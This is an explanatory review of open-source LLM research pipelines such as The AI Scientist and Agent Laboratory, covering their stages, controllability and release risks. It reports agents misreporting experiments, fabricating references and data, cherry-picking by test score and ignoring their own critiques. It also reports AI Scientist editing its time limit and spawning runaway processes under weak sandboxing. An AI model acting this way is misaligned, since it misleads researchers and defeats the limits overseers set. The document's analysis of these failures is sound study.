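# Open-source toolkits for automated research with LLM agents: extensibility, controllability and the risks of wide access

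## How a research pipeline works and what is released when it is opened

An automated research pipeline is software that takes a topic or question and carries it through literature search, experiments and writing to a finished paper. A large language model (LLM), trained to produce text and code, does the reasoning and writing. The model becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop in which the model chooses an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. A pipeline chains many such loops together. The AI Scientist, introduced by the Japanese company Sakana AI in 2024, was the first widely noticed example. Several groups have since published toolkits, which are code that other people can use to run, change or extend a pipeline. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) distinguishes these paper-producing pipelines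 from simpler loops in which an agent keeps revising a single training script.

Most pipelines do research on machine learning. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) focused The AI Scientist on that field, where experiments typically run entirely on a computer.

### One request, stage by stage

Suppose a user asks whether label smoothing helps a small image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into categories such as cats and lorries. In ordinary training, the network learns to give the correct category a probability of 100%. Label smoothing lowers that target to about 90% and spreads the rest over the other categories, which is meant to make the network less overconfident.

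The model first plans the research by turning the request into a hypothesis and a list of experiments. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ResearchArena, a deliberately thin pipeline whose stages communicate through files, which makes the hand-overs easy to see. They gave the whole job to Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code, three general-purpose coding agents that edit files and run programs. Planning in ResearchArena produces a proposal, a short summary with the hypothesis and the results that would refute it, and a plan that names data sets, comparisons and measures. For label smoothing, the plan might be to train the same network five times with smoothing and five times without, and to compare accuracy on pictures held back for the test.

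A plan fails when its measurement cannot answer the question. For instance, comparing the training loss of the two networks would be meaningless because smoothing changes the formula for the loss. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight combinations of agent software and model on 100 tasks taken from published science. In 52.5% of the 800 runs, the agent claimed that an experiment tested a hypothesis when it did not. Another agent judged every run by reading its code, logs and report. On 50 runs that human experts also labelled, its verdicts matched theirs with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

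The next stage is the literature search, which some pipelines run before planning or alongside it. A language model cannot open a database by itself, so it writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and supplies its inputs, and the surrounding program executes the call. An example on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) calls a tool named "search" with one input, the word "otters". The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common interface for such calls that lets one program use many tools and data sources in the same way. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares it to a USB-C socket. For the classifier, the query might be "label smoothing small networks". The tool returns titles and abstracts, the program adds them to the model's input, and the stage passes on a bibliography.

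That bibliography may contain papers that do not exist. Zhang and colleagues found fabricated or wrongly described references in 8% of the papers that Codex wrote, 36% of Claude Code's and 72% of Kimi Code's. In about a third of the runs that Fei and colleagues examined, the agent did not use what it had retrieved when it designed the experiment. For example, a pipeline could find earlier work showing that the benefit of smoothing depends on network size, and still test only one size.

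The coding agent then writes the training script, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. It normally works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, machines and networks the code can reach. The output is accuracy figures, logs and plots. Crashes and other engineering faults made up 7.9% of the faults that Fei and colleagues counted. Far more often, the code ran but did something other than what the report described, which happened in 72.1% of runs.

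Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for such silent faults in two open pipelines, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. They used an invented puzzle about coloured shapes that the models could not have seen in training. Neither pipeline trained on the test data, but both sometimes made up a data set, or used only part of the one supplied, without saying so in the paper. Both also consulted test scores when choosing which experiments to report. If label smoothing had no effect, for example, and an agent tested five strengths of it against one plain network, all six networks would be equally likely to score highest by chance. A smoothed network would therefore come first five times in six, and reporting only that result would make smoothing look like an improvement.

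In the writing stage, the model receives the plan, results and plots and fills in a conference template. ResearchArena's instructions required every number in the paper to match the stored results exactly, but manual inspection found mismatches between papers and their own results or code in 5% of cases for Codex, 31% for Claude Code and 77% for Kimi Code. This spread suggests that the mismatch rate depends heavily on the agent. Fei and colleagues point out that the file needed to refute a false claim is usually in the same folder as the report, but no step in the run compares the two.

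The last stage is review by an automated reviewer, a language model prompted to score papers as a conference reviewer would. It returns a score and a list of weaknesses, and the pipeline may send the paper back for revision. Many such reviewers have the weakness that they read only the paper. Zhang and colleagues tried one on 200 human-written submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Human reviewers had scored the accepted papers 1.52 points above the rejected ones on a ten-point scale, but the gap in the automated reviewer's scores was only 0.25 points. When reviewing agents could also open the code and logs, average scores for machine-written papers fell by 0.42 to 0.86 points. Luo and colleagues similarly found that a model prompted to detect methodological faults was right in 51% of its verdicts when it saw only the paper and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

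In 82.5% of the runs in the study by Fei and colleagues, the agent's self-review identified a critical flaw, but the final report kept the conclusion unchanged. This happened because nothing in those runs required the agent to revise the report in response to its review. The figure should be read with some caution, since human experts agreed less on the group of faults it belongs to.

Such an obligation would belong in the orchestration layer, the software that assigns work to agents, passes results between them and checks each stage. Fei and colleagues suggest that this layer could block a report until either the result or the claim changes, but they did not test the idea. The layer also determines how much a person sees. In the pipeline described in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the user interacts only with a management agent. After the research agent gets its instructions,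 it receives only fixed messages to resume, the critique it requested and the review.

### Adding tools and keeping control

Toolkit developers tend to promise extensibility and controllability. *TINYSCIENTIST* (Yu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit designed for both, with replaceable tools, spending limits and safety checks. Readers can look for either property in the code.

Extensibility is how easily a user can add or replace tools, models, stages or research fields. A user can test it by adding something and counting what else has to change. *A Lightweight Modular Framework for Constructing Autonomous Agents* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2026) describes AgentForge, a general-purpose framework designed on the principle that a new skill or model should require no change to the core. Each skill in AgentForge declares its inputs and outputs, and a user can join two skills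 whenever the outputs of one fit the inputs of the other. A toolkit whose workflow code calls each outside service directly is less extensible, because replacing a service means rewriting the workflow.

Controllability is how well a user can set limits, see what the agents do, and correct or stop them. A toolkit is more controllable if the program enforces the spending limit instead of only stating it in a prompt, as ResearchArena does with its rule about matching numbers. It is also more controllable if a log records every tool call, if the user can edit the plan before any code runs, and if the stop button also stops jobs that the agent has started on other machines.

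Extensibility and controllability conflict as soon as someone adds a tool. Suppose a user wants a more reliable answer about label smoothing and connects a tool that rents graphics processors from a cloud provider. The pipeline can now train a hundred networks instead of ten. It can also spend money, copy data out of the sandbox and leave rented machines running after the paper is done, so someone has to watch for all three.

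The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a model discover and call tools automatically and leaves most of the oversight to others. Its specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but each application decides how, or whether, to offer that. Approving every call by hand is hardly realistic, because the runs in the study by Fei and colleagues averaged 92 steps, and a person who faces that many prompts for one paper will soon approve them in bulk. A toolkit could ask for approval only when a call spends money or leaves the sandbox. Someone must then sort the tools into harmless and risky ones, and the specification warns applications not to trust a tool's description of its own behaviour unless it comes from a trusted server. The list of tools that a server offers may also change over time, so a user who checked it last week may not know what the agent can do today.

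### Code, weights, services and papers

People call a research pipeline "open" when any of four things is public: the pipeline code, the language model's weights, a hosted service or the generated papers. The code includes the prompts, the order of the stages and the checks between them. The weights are the model's trained parameters, and anybody can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement. A hosted service lets outsiders use the pipeline through a website, while the operator can still monitor use, refuse requests or shut the service down. The generated papers may be released with or without the code and logs behind them.

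Groups differ in what they release. Yu and colleagues published their code, an installable package and a hosted demonstration. The company Analemma kept its pipeline, FARS, closed, but Zhang and colleagues were still able to score 102 of the papers it had produced. Zhang and colleagues released all 117 of their own agents' papers with the code, logs and reviews, so outsiders can check far more than they could with a paper alone.

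Toolkits usually call a separate language model rather than include one, and users can sometimes choose the model through a configuration setting. AgentForge, for example, runs the same agent code on a model hosted by OpenAI or on one stored on the user's own computer. This choice affects how much control remains after release. Anyone who downloads pipeline code can delete its safety checks, but if the code calls a closed model, every request to the model still passes through the servers of its developer, who can refuse the request, keep records or suspend the account. This protection is incomplete because a pipeline splits a project into many small requests that may each look harmless. If the user runs an open-weight model on their own machine, no outside party can monitor or block requests in this way, and nobody can recall the copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research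 Priorities* (2026) notes that the user can also switch off external filters and retrain the model.

For scientific work, though, a downloadable model is often better than a closed one. A downloaded copy stays the same, so another group can repeat the label-smoothing study with it years later, whereas the developer of a closed model may change or retire it and make a published result impossible to repeat. Researchers can also run a downloaded model on their own computers, so confidential data can stay in-house.

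### Marginal risk

If a pipeline causes harm that was just as easy to cause before its release, the release is not to blame. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) therefore proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which is how much they increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search. For toolkits, marginal risk is the added risk of careless or malicious harm compared with what people could already do without the release. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the assessment in six steps: specify the threat, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defences, present evidence of what the release adds, consider how hard the added risk is to defend against, and state the uncertainties and assumptions.

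The risk a toolkit adds depends on the baseline of what people can already do without it. In 2026 a person with no toolkit can pay for a coding agent. The thin pipeline of Zhang and colleagues produced papers for about $9 each, compared with a reported cost of about $1,040 for FARS, and the automated reviewer gave Claude Code's papers a higher average score than those from FARS, 5.45 to 5.06. That reviewer barely separates good papers from bad ones, so the scores are poor evidence of equal quality, but they do indicate that an elaborate pipeline is no longer necessary to produce something that looks like a paper. Each release also raises the baseline, so a long series of toolkits can add a great deal of risk even if each one adds little to the one before.

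Four risks matter most for research toolkits, and each calls for its own comparison:

- Unreliable results: papers whose claims do not follow from what the agents did. The comparison is with the errors of human researchers and of people who already use coding agents on their own.
- Agents exceeding their limits: actions that the user did not allow, such as overspending or reaching machines outside the sandbox. Here the baseline is the same agent without the pipeline around it.
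- Dangerous research: help with work that could injure people, including dual-use research, whose results could serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The release has to be set against what search engines, published papers and existing models already provide.
- Overloaded peer review: more submissions than volunteer reviewers can read with care. Yamada and colleagues list this among the dangers of their own system, and the relevant baseline is the number of papers that people would submit anyway.

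## The AI Scientist: from fixed templates to open-ended search

The AI Scientist has two versions, which differ mainly in how much a person has to prepare before the agents start. Version 1, which Sakana AI released in 2024 with researchers from Oxford and the University of British Columbia, needs working experiment code for every new topic. Version 2 followed in 2025 and needs only a description of the topic. The 2026 paper by Yamada and colleagues in *Nature* covers both. The code for both versions is public under a permissive licence, so outsiders can run it and check the developers' claims.

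### Version 1: a person writes the starting code

A template for version 1 is a folder with a script that trains a model and records the results, a script that draws the plots, one or two seed ideas and a blank conference paper. The developers ran the system on three templates. One covers small language models, and another covers diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The third covers grokking, which is when a network suddenly starts to answer new examples correctly long after it has memorised its training examples. A user who wanted to study label smoothing would first have to write a script that trains an image classifier without it and reports the accuracy.

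The pipeline then works in a fixed order. The language model reads the script and proposes changes to it that could lead to a paper, each with a plan and the model's own ratings for interest, novelty and feasibility. Its earlier ideas are part of the input for each new one, so the list grows through variations on them. To check whether an idea is new, the model can search Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, for up to ten rounds. Each query returns the ten best matches, and the model then searches again or labels the idea novel or not novel.

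When an idea passes, an open-source coding assistant called Aider edits the script. The pipeline runs up to five experiments in sequence, with two hours for each. If one crashes, the pipeline sends the error message back to Aider for another attempt, at most four times. After each run, the model takes notes that guide the next experiment and later supply the material for the paper. Aider writes the paper into the blank template section by section, and an automated reviewer scores the result.

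Yamada and colleagues put the cost at about $10 to $15 per paper. A run of some 50 ideas took about 12 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. Claude Sonnet 3.5, the best of the four models they tried, turned 81 of 154 ideas into papers that the typesetting software could convert to PDF. GPT-4o, which struggled with the typesetting language, produced only 43 such papers.

The developers also closely examined one of the papers, which proposed a diffusion model with two branches, one for the overall shape of the data and one for fine detail. The main results matched the experiment logs exactly, but the paper named the wrong type of graphics processor; the agent had no way of knowing the right one. The paper also reported a rise in an error measure from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", although lower was better. The code had a subtler fault. The detail branch was supposed to work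 on an enlarged version of the input but used only two of its dimensions, so the enlargement had practically no effect. The method still beat the original model on some data sets, but the developers suspected that the reason was not the one given in the paper. They compared the work to that of an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea without fully understanding why it succeeds.

### An outside test of version 1

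By early February 2025, users had copied the version 1 repository on GitHub more than 1,300 times, but some of the system's most enthusiastic reviewers had never run it. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested it on a topic for which the developers had supplied no template. They asked it for ways to cut the energy use of recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. A third-year computer science student set up the system and wrote the template, which trained a simple method for predicting film ratings on a standard data set. They used GPT-4o as the language model.

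The team had assumed that a prompt would be enough to start the system, but they had to supply experiment code in a particular format. They note that users cannot simply drop in existing code. If extensibility is measured by how much else has to change to add something new, version 1 does poorly on new topics, because each one requires a new program.

Five of the twelve proposed experiments (42%) failed because of coding errors. This rate is uncertain because there were only twelve experiments, on one topic and with one model, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 72%. The experiments that ran often gave flawed or misleading results. One that was meant to save energy had higher reported accuracy but used more computing power.

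The novelty check approved several well-known ideas, including micro-batching, in which a program splits the training data into very small groups and updates the model after each. Beel and colleagues blame simple keyword searches. The developers' published prompt may also contribute, since it instructs the model to call an idea novel if enough searching has found no overlapping paper. A badly worded query that finds nothing therefore counts in favour of the idea. The risk is highest when the model invents a new name for an old technique, because the older papers will not contain that name.

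The manuscripts had a median of five citations, and only five of the 34 cited works dated from 2020 or later. Some papers contained invented numbers, and at least one still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Even so, Beel and colleagues called the system a significant leap forward. Each paper cost them $6 to $15 and took 3.5 hours of human work, and they thought a reviewer or lecturer who only skimmed one might believe a person had written it. This is awkward for peer review, because the papers are cheap to produce but reviewers have to read them carefully to see that they are bad.

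Sakana AI had acknowledged some of these faults from the start, warning in its 2024 announcement that the system could implement its ideas incorrectly or compare them unfairly with existing methods. The company's 2026 summary of the project does not mention the outside evaluation, but the *Nature* paper acknowledges much of what the evaluation found. Yamada and colleagues write that the system can still produce a paper on an existing idea without detecting that it isn't new. They advise readers to treat its papers as hints worth following up and not to take the results at face value.

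But they also describe a poor version 1 paper whose idea was worth pursuing. It proposed studying grokking by measuring how far a network can be compressed. A human team later published essentially the same idea in a physics journal, with a deeper and better-executed study. This is one case among hundreds of generated papers, so it is weak evidence of how often the system has good ideas.

### Version 2: a search tree replaces the template

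In *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), Yamada, Lange and colleagues gave two reasons for changing version 1's design. A person had to write a new template for each topic, and the strict sequence of experiments led to short-sighted research because each change built directly on the one before. If an early choice was poor, version 1 could not go back and try another.

Version 2 starts with a short research proposal, similar to an abstract, and searches the literature while it is forming the idea. A program called the experiment manager then takes the proposal through four stages:

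1. Preliminary investigation: the model writes a first version of the experiment from scratch. The stage ends when the code runs without errors.
2. Tuning: the system tries different settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how strongly a network changes after each batch of examples. The stage ends when training has settled down and the code has worked on at least two data sets.
3. Main experiments: the system tests the hypothesis itself until it has used up its computing budget.
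4. Ablation studies: the system removes or changes one component at a time to see which of them matter, again until the budget runs out.

Within each stage, the pipeline builds a tree of attempts. Each node contains one complete attempt, including its plan, script, results, plots and any error messages. If the script crashes, the program marks the node as buggy. A model that can read images then checks the plots, and a missing legend or misleading axis also makes the node buggy. The pipeline next picks several nodes and extends them in parallel, trying to repair the buggy ones and writing improved versions of the experiments in the working ones. A language model selects the most promising working nodes based on their scores, how training progressed and the quality of the plots.

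For the label-smoothing question, the first stage might produce several classifiers, some of which crash. The tuning stage would take the best working one, and the tuned version would be the starting point for comparing results with and without smoothing. If one way of adding smoothing worked badly, the search could return to an earlier node and try another, which version 1 could not do. At the end of a stage, the system repeats the best experiment with different random starting values so the paper can report an average and a spread.

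Version 2's largest gain is in the range of topics it can study. A user can change the topic by editing a paragraph of text, and the system can download many public data sets from the online repository Hugging Face. Users can add a private data set by storing it locally and describing it in the prompt. The developers can also assign a different language model to each job. In one configuration, OpenAI's o3 generated ideas and criticised code while Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code. Version 2 no longer uses Aider, although a later system, The Agentic Scientist, again builds on ready-made coding agents.

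In practice, the range of topics is narrower than "any topic" suggests. To get a paper on a real-world problem, the developers picked data sets by hand from the website Kaggle and rewrote the prompt to favour fields such as agriculture and public health. They then went through 136 generated ideas to find one that suited a data set on crop pests.

The new design makes it harder for a person to predict what the system will do. With a template, the user chooses the data, the comparison method and the measure of success before any agent starts, and can see every later change to a known script. In version 2 the model makes these choices. The rule for leaving the tuning stage is also unclear. The main text of the *Nature* paper requires stable training and two data sets, whereas its supplement requires the code to beat a baseline on measures that the language model defined after generating the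 idea.

The search also increases the risk of reporting a lucky result. For the workshop papers described below, the developers allowed up to 57 nodes, 21 in the first stage and 12 in each of the other three, and the system repeatedly kept the best. Rerunning the winning experiment with new random values corrects for a lucky start, but not for choosing the winner by its test score, as version 2 sometimes did in the study by Luo and colleagues.

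Yamada and colleagues report that papers improved as the search tree grew. They tested four tree sizes and generated six papers at each, all based on the same three ideas, and the automated reviewer scored them. The trend is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three ideas and a reviewer that has weaknesses.

### The workshop test

In 2025 the developers submitted three papers written by version 2 to the ICLR workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which collects negative results and failures in deep learning. The conference leadership and workshop organisers agreed to the test, and a university ethics board approved it. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were machine-generated, but not which ones, and could decline to review any paper that might be machine-generated.

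People chose the three papers, but nobody edited them. The system generated 161 ideas, and the team selected three. The system then made 30 experimental attempts at these ideas and produced 37 write-ups, from which the team kept one paper per idea. They checked whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code followed the plan, and whether citations and figures appeared properly. The developers argue that the same papers would have existed without this filter, only among many worse ones. That is true, and it supports their claim that a machine can write an acceptable workshop paper. But users still cannot judge how good the next paper will be, because no human reviewer scored the other 34 write-ups.

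One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, which placed it in the top 45% of submissions, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. The other two did not meet the standard for acceptance. The developers had already decided to withdraw all three whatever the outcome, because they did not want to set a precedent before the research community had agreed on rules for machine-written papers.

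One acceptance out of three submissions is less impressive given that the workshop accepted 70% of papers. Three typical submissions would average about two acceptances, and if each had an independent 70% chance, the probability of at least one acceptance would be 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. The result is therefore slightly worse than expected from ordinary workshop papers, even after human selection, though three papers are far too few to measure the difference. The developers reviewed the papers themselves and concluded that one met the workshop's standard and none met that of the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

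The successful paper was about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The system added a penalty to the training of a network that solved arithmetic expressions, which was meant to help the network solve expressions it had not seen. The penalty did not improve performance and sometimes made it worse, but the reviewers liked the honest negative result. They asked for a clearer explanation of why the penalty should have worked, and for tests on other tasks and types of network.

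The developers found further problems when they examined the paper and its code. About 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, because the script drew both sets at random and never checked for duplicates. This is a serious flaw in a study of how well a network handles new expressions. A reader of the paper alone could hardly have noticed the duplicates, but a carefully written template would have separated the two sets before the agents began. The paper was also unclear about which part of the network the penalty applied to. It applied to the inputs after their conversion into numbers, but one reviewer, who recommended acceptance with a score of 7 and considerable confidence, described it as applying to the network's internal memory.

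Two companies ran similar tests with their systems, Carl and Zochi. Yamada and colleagues, who developed a competing system, say that people edited Carl's papers and steered Zochi's experiments. They also note that neither system is openly available, so outsiders cannot easily check how much help the systems had. The duplicates in the successful ICLR paper are known because the AI Scientist's developers published the data from the workshop experiment and analysed the code.

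### The automated reviewer and its errors

To judge papers in large numbers, the developers built an automated reviewer on OpenAI's o4-mini model. It reads the text of a paper five separate times and writes a review each time, following the guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. The same model then acts as an area chair, the person at a conference who weighs a paper's reviews, and combines the five into a meta-review with one set of scores and a decision to accept or reject.

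The five reviews come from the same model with the same prompt, so combining them can cancel out random variation but not a shared bias. The developers' tests fit this explanation. Moving from one review to five reduced wrong rejections from 15% to 9%, but wrong acceptances fell only from 45% to 42%, well within the margin of error.

The developers then compared the automated reviewer's decisions with ICLR's. They used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, which the model might have seen in training, and a set from 2025, which it could not have. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Guessing gives about 50%. The reviewer reached 69% on the older papers and 66% on those from 2025.

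The human comparison comes from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which about a tenth of the submissions went to two independent committees. If one committee's decisions are treated as correct, the other's balanced accuracy was 66%, the same as the automated reviewer's. On this basis, Sakana AI states that the automated reviewer "matches human performance".

The automated reviewer and the human committees had the same balanced accuracy but tended to make opposite kinds of error. On the 2025 papers, the automated reviewer wrongly accepted about 52% of the rejected papers and wrongly rejected 17% of the accepted ones. For the human committees, these rates were 17% and 52%. Lenient and strict reviewers are useful for different purposes. When someone wants to pick out the good papers from a pipeline that produces many weak ones, wrong acceptances matter much more than wrong rejections.

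If a pipeline writes 1,000 papers and 50 are good, the automated reviewer accepts about 42 of the good papers (83%) and 494 of the 950 bad ones (52%). Of the roughly 536 accepted papers, only about 8% are good, slightly better than the 5% in the full set. The table compares this result with those of the human committees and of a stricter version of the reviewer, which the developers told to reject papers when uncertain.

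| Reviewer | Bad papers accepted | Good papers rejected | Papers that pass, of 1,000 | Share of these that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer, 2025 papers | 52% | 17% | about 536 | about 8% |
| Automated reviewer, told to reject when uncertain | 18% | 41% | about 200 | about 15% |
| Human committees, NeurIPS 2021 | 17% | 52% | about 186 | about 13% |

This calculation depends on several assumptions. The figure of 50 good papers is invented, and "good" means only that a conference would have accepted the paper. The error rates come from human-written papers and may differ for machine-written ones, which can look polished and still be wrong. The rates also have margins of error of several percentage points, and the figures for the stricter prompt come from a separate test. The result depends most on the share of good papers. In the 2025 test set, about 44% of the papers had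 been accepted, and with that mixture about 56% of the papers that pass would be good. The reviewer is therefore moderately useful on a typical set of conference submissions but nearly useless on a large batch of mostly bad papers.

The comparison probably makes the automated reviewer look better than it is, for two reasons. The accepted ICLR papers were final versions, which could be improved after review, while the rejected ones were original submissions, so the two groups were easier to tell apart than if all the papers had been original submissions. The human figures also come from a different conference and year, as Yamada and colleagues acknowledge. In addition, the human error rates include the noise in both committees' decisions, so a disagreement does not show which committee was wrong.

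The balance of errors depends partly on how strict the prompt is. The developers kept the more lenient prompt because the stricter one brought no meaningful overall gain. Someone filtering a large number of generated papers would have reason to choose the stricter one, although in the example above about 85% of the papers that passed would still be bad.

The reviewer's scores also support the developers' most ambitious claim, that papers get better as newer language models replace older ones. The developers found a clear correlation between a model's release date and the scores of its papers. Newer models may well do better research, but they also write more fluently, and a reviewer without access to code or logs cannot reliably separate the two effects.

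A low review score does not stop a paper, either. Sakana AI's announcement presented reviews as feedback for improving a project, but the *Nature* paper says the system cannot yet go through rebuttal or revision. This may be why *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026), a comparison of several research pipelines, lists both versions as lacking an integrated review.

### Edited time limits and weak isolation

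When an experiment exceeded its two-hour limit, Version 1 was supposed to make the code faster, but it sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one such edit, which raised the limit to four hours. In another run, the system added a command that made the experiment script launch a new copy of itself. Each copy launched another, and the number of processes grew out of control until the script crashed.

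The design of version 1 could explain the edit. When a run fails, the pipeline gives the coding assistant the error message and the faulty code and prompts it to fix the problem. The pipeline reports a time-out like any other error, and extending the limit is an easy fix. The agent need not have been trying to escape control, but the edit is still a failure of control because a limit can't reliably constrain an agent that can edit the file containing it.

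Other incidents had more ordinary causes. One script saved a copy of the model after every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. Others imported unfamiliar software libraries. Yamada and colleagues say the system had "minimal direct sandboxing", but its developers told Dharna and colleagues that they had run the code in "a controlled sandbox". Cong Lu and Jeff Clune co-wrote both papers.

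The two accounts may use the word differently. According to the *Nature* paper, code generated by version 2 may only read and write files inside a working folder for each run. Separate folders keep runs apart, but they don't confine the code unless the operating system enforces the restriction, because an ordinary Python program can open any file or network connection that its user can. The incidents fit the weaker description better, since proper limits on processes and storage would have stopped the runaway script and the terabyte of saved models early.

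The developers now strongly recommend running the system in a container, an isolated environment enforced by the operating system, with restricted internet access and limits on storage and processes. The time limit also needs to be enforced by a separate program that the agent cannot edit. Beel and colleagues published a container set-up with their code, so outsiders can add this kind of isolation. However, a container meant to make experiments repeatable does not necessarily restrict network access, and the system still works if a user ignores the recommendation.

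Internet access is the hardest part to restrict, because version 2 needs it to search Semantic Scholar, download data sets and call models on their developers' servers. A user can allow only the addresses needed for these tasks, but must then add an exception for every new tool or data source. Loose limits also helped occasionally. In one case, a template failed to create an output folder and the system fixed the mistake by itself.

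Running a coding agent without a sandbox carries similar risks, but The AI Scientist adds long periods without supervision. Version 2 can work for up to 15 hours on one paper and run several scripts at once, so a mistake has longer to spread before anyone checks. Weak isolation also occurs outside early public toolkits. In 2026, leading AI laboratories disclosed that their own agents had reached outside organisations' systems during tests.

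## Agent Laboratory and ResearStudio: where a person can step in

The AI Scientist gives its user little to do between the first prompt and the finished paper. Two open toolkits from 2025 let a person correct the agents along the way. Agent Laboratory, from the chip company AMD, Johns Hopkins University and ETH Zurich, can stop after each step for feedback. ResearStudio, from the Southern University of Science and Technology and a group called Resear AI, lets the user interrupt at any moment.

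### How Agent Laboratory divides the work

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) starts from a person's research idea, whereas The AI Scientist generates its own. Agent Laboratory works in three stages: literature review, experimentation and report writing. It returns code and a report, which the developers intend as a basis for the researcher's own, larger experiment and paper.

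The agents have the job titles of a university research group: PhD student, postdoc, professor, machine-learning engineer and software engineer. Each is a language model with its own prompt and list of commands. In the literature review, the PhD student agent searches an archive of preprints and reads the abstracts of the 20 best matches. It opens the papers that look relevant and adds them to its review until it has a set number of papers.

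Experimentation has four steps. First, the PhD student and postdoc agents discuss a plan until they agree. For the label-smoothing question, they would settle on a network, a set of pictures and a list of comparisons. The engineer agents then write the code that loads the data. Next, the mle-solver module writes the experiment code, runs it and keeps revising it. A language model scores each version from 0 to 1 for how well the code and its output follow the plan. The module then builds on the highest-scoring versions. Finally, the PhD student and postdoc agents agree on what the results mean. They are prompted for "an exciting interpretation that could make a compelling paper", which is a poor instruction for a study that may find that label smoothing makes no difference.

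In the last stage, a second module drafts a paper with eight fixed sections and edits it line by line, guided by scores from an automated reviewer adapted from The AI Scientist. Three reviewer agents then comment on the report, and the PhD student agent decides whether to finish or return to an earlier step. It can choose to finish even when the reviewers have raised a serious criticism.

### Feedback after each step

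In autonomous mode, the user supplies the idea and the agents do everything else. In co-pilot mode, the pipeline pauses after each step for the user to review the output. The user can then let the pipeline continue or make the agents repeat the step with written notes, for instance to add a missing paper or technique. There are seven steps, so the user makes at least seven decisions.

The developers tested autonomous mode on five questions, such as whether language models are sensitive to word order in multiple-choice tests. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, each wrote a paper on every question, for a total of 15. Ten volunteer PhD students rated three papers each. The average score was 3.8 on the NeurIPS conference's ten-point scale, compared with about 5.9 for papers that the conference accepts. The students rated the usefulness of such a tool more favorably, with averages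 of 4.0 to 4.4 out of 5 for the three models. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these scores, and the prices below, describe the toolkit as it was in early 2025.

The automated reviewer gave the same papers an average of 6.1, which would put them above the average accepted paper. It also ranked the models in the opposite order, slightly preferring GPT-4o, while the PhD students put o1-preview first and GPT-4o last. The writing module revises each report to score well with this kind of reviewer, which probably explains part of the inflation and means the scores are not an independent judgement of the results.

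In the co-pilot test, each researcher guided the toolkit in producing two papers, one on a topic of their own and one on a question from the list. Outside researchers gave these papers an average of 4.38, 0.58 higher than the autonomous ones. Schmidgall and colleagues call the improvement significant, but the evidence is weak. The averages for each kind of topic are all multiples of a quarter point, which suggests there were only four participants and eight papers. Half of those papers were also on topics that the autonomous runs had not covered. Ratings for technical quality and soundness rose most, while those for significance and contribution hardly changed.

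The people who had guided the agents scored their own papers lower than the outsiders did, at 4.13. They also rated the experiments 2.38 out of 5, whereas readers had given 3.2 to the experiments in papers that the same model, o1-mini, produced autonomously. The developers attribute this to the difficulty of getting the agents to carry out a researcher's exact vision. The guides may also have given lower scores because they had followed each step of the work and knew of weaknesses that a reader of the finished paper could not see. The study cannot separate the two explanations. Participants' feedback included a request for better ways to inspect intermediate results, so even they may not have seen enough of the work.

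A user who checks the results before the writing begins would easily catch some of the failures the developers observed. For example, experiments sometimes ended with 0% accuracy for every method, and the agents ran out of steps before they corrected the fault. The mle-solver module also sometimes ran system commands on the host computer. The developers saw no harm from this but recommended safeguards. A checkpoint at the end of a step comes too late to undo some effects these commands may have, such as a message already sent.

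### The 84% saving

Schmidgall and colleagues claim that Agent Laboratory costs 84% less than earlier autonomous research methods. The figure compares its cost of $2.33 per paper when using GPT-4o with about $15 for The AI Scientist. The AI Scientist's developers gave a range of $10 to $15, and against $10 the saving is 77%. The saving also depends on the model Agent Laboratory uses. A paper cost $7.51 with o1-mini. With o1-preview, the human raters' favourite, it cost $13.10, only 13% less than $15.

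The two systems do somewhat different work, since Agent Laboratory receives its idea from the user. The comparison also leaves out human time. A run with GPT-4o took about 19 minutes. If a co-pilot user spent five minutes at each of the seven stops, that would add 35 minutes, which at $40 an hour would cost about $23, ten times the model fees. The five minutes and the wage are assumptions, but a careful reader is unlikely to need less time. The 84% saving therefore applies to autonomous mode, but the higher ratings came from co-pilot mode, which costs more once the user's time is counted.

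### ResearStudio: a plan that stays open to edits

ResearStudio (Yang and Weng, 2025) is a deep-research agent that answers a question by searching the web, reading files and running code, and then writes a report. It is narrower than Agent Laboratory, with no separate stages for designing experiments or reviewing a paper. Yang and Weng designed it in response to agents that don't let the user correct a mistake once a run has started.

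A planner agent writes the plan as a list of tasks in a text file. An executor agent carries out the first unfinished task with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the planner then checks the result and updates the list. For a question about the GDP of the United States, the tasks might be to gather the figures, plot them and summarise them in a report.

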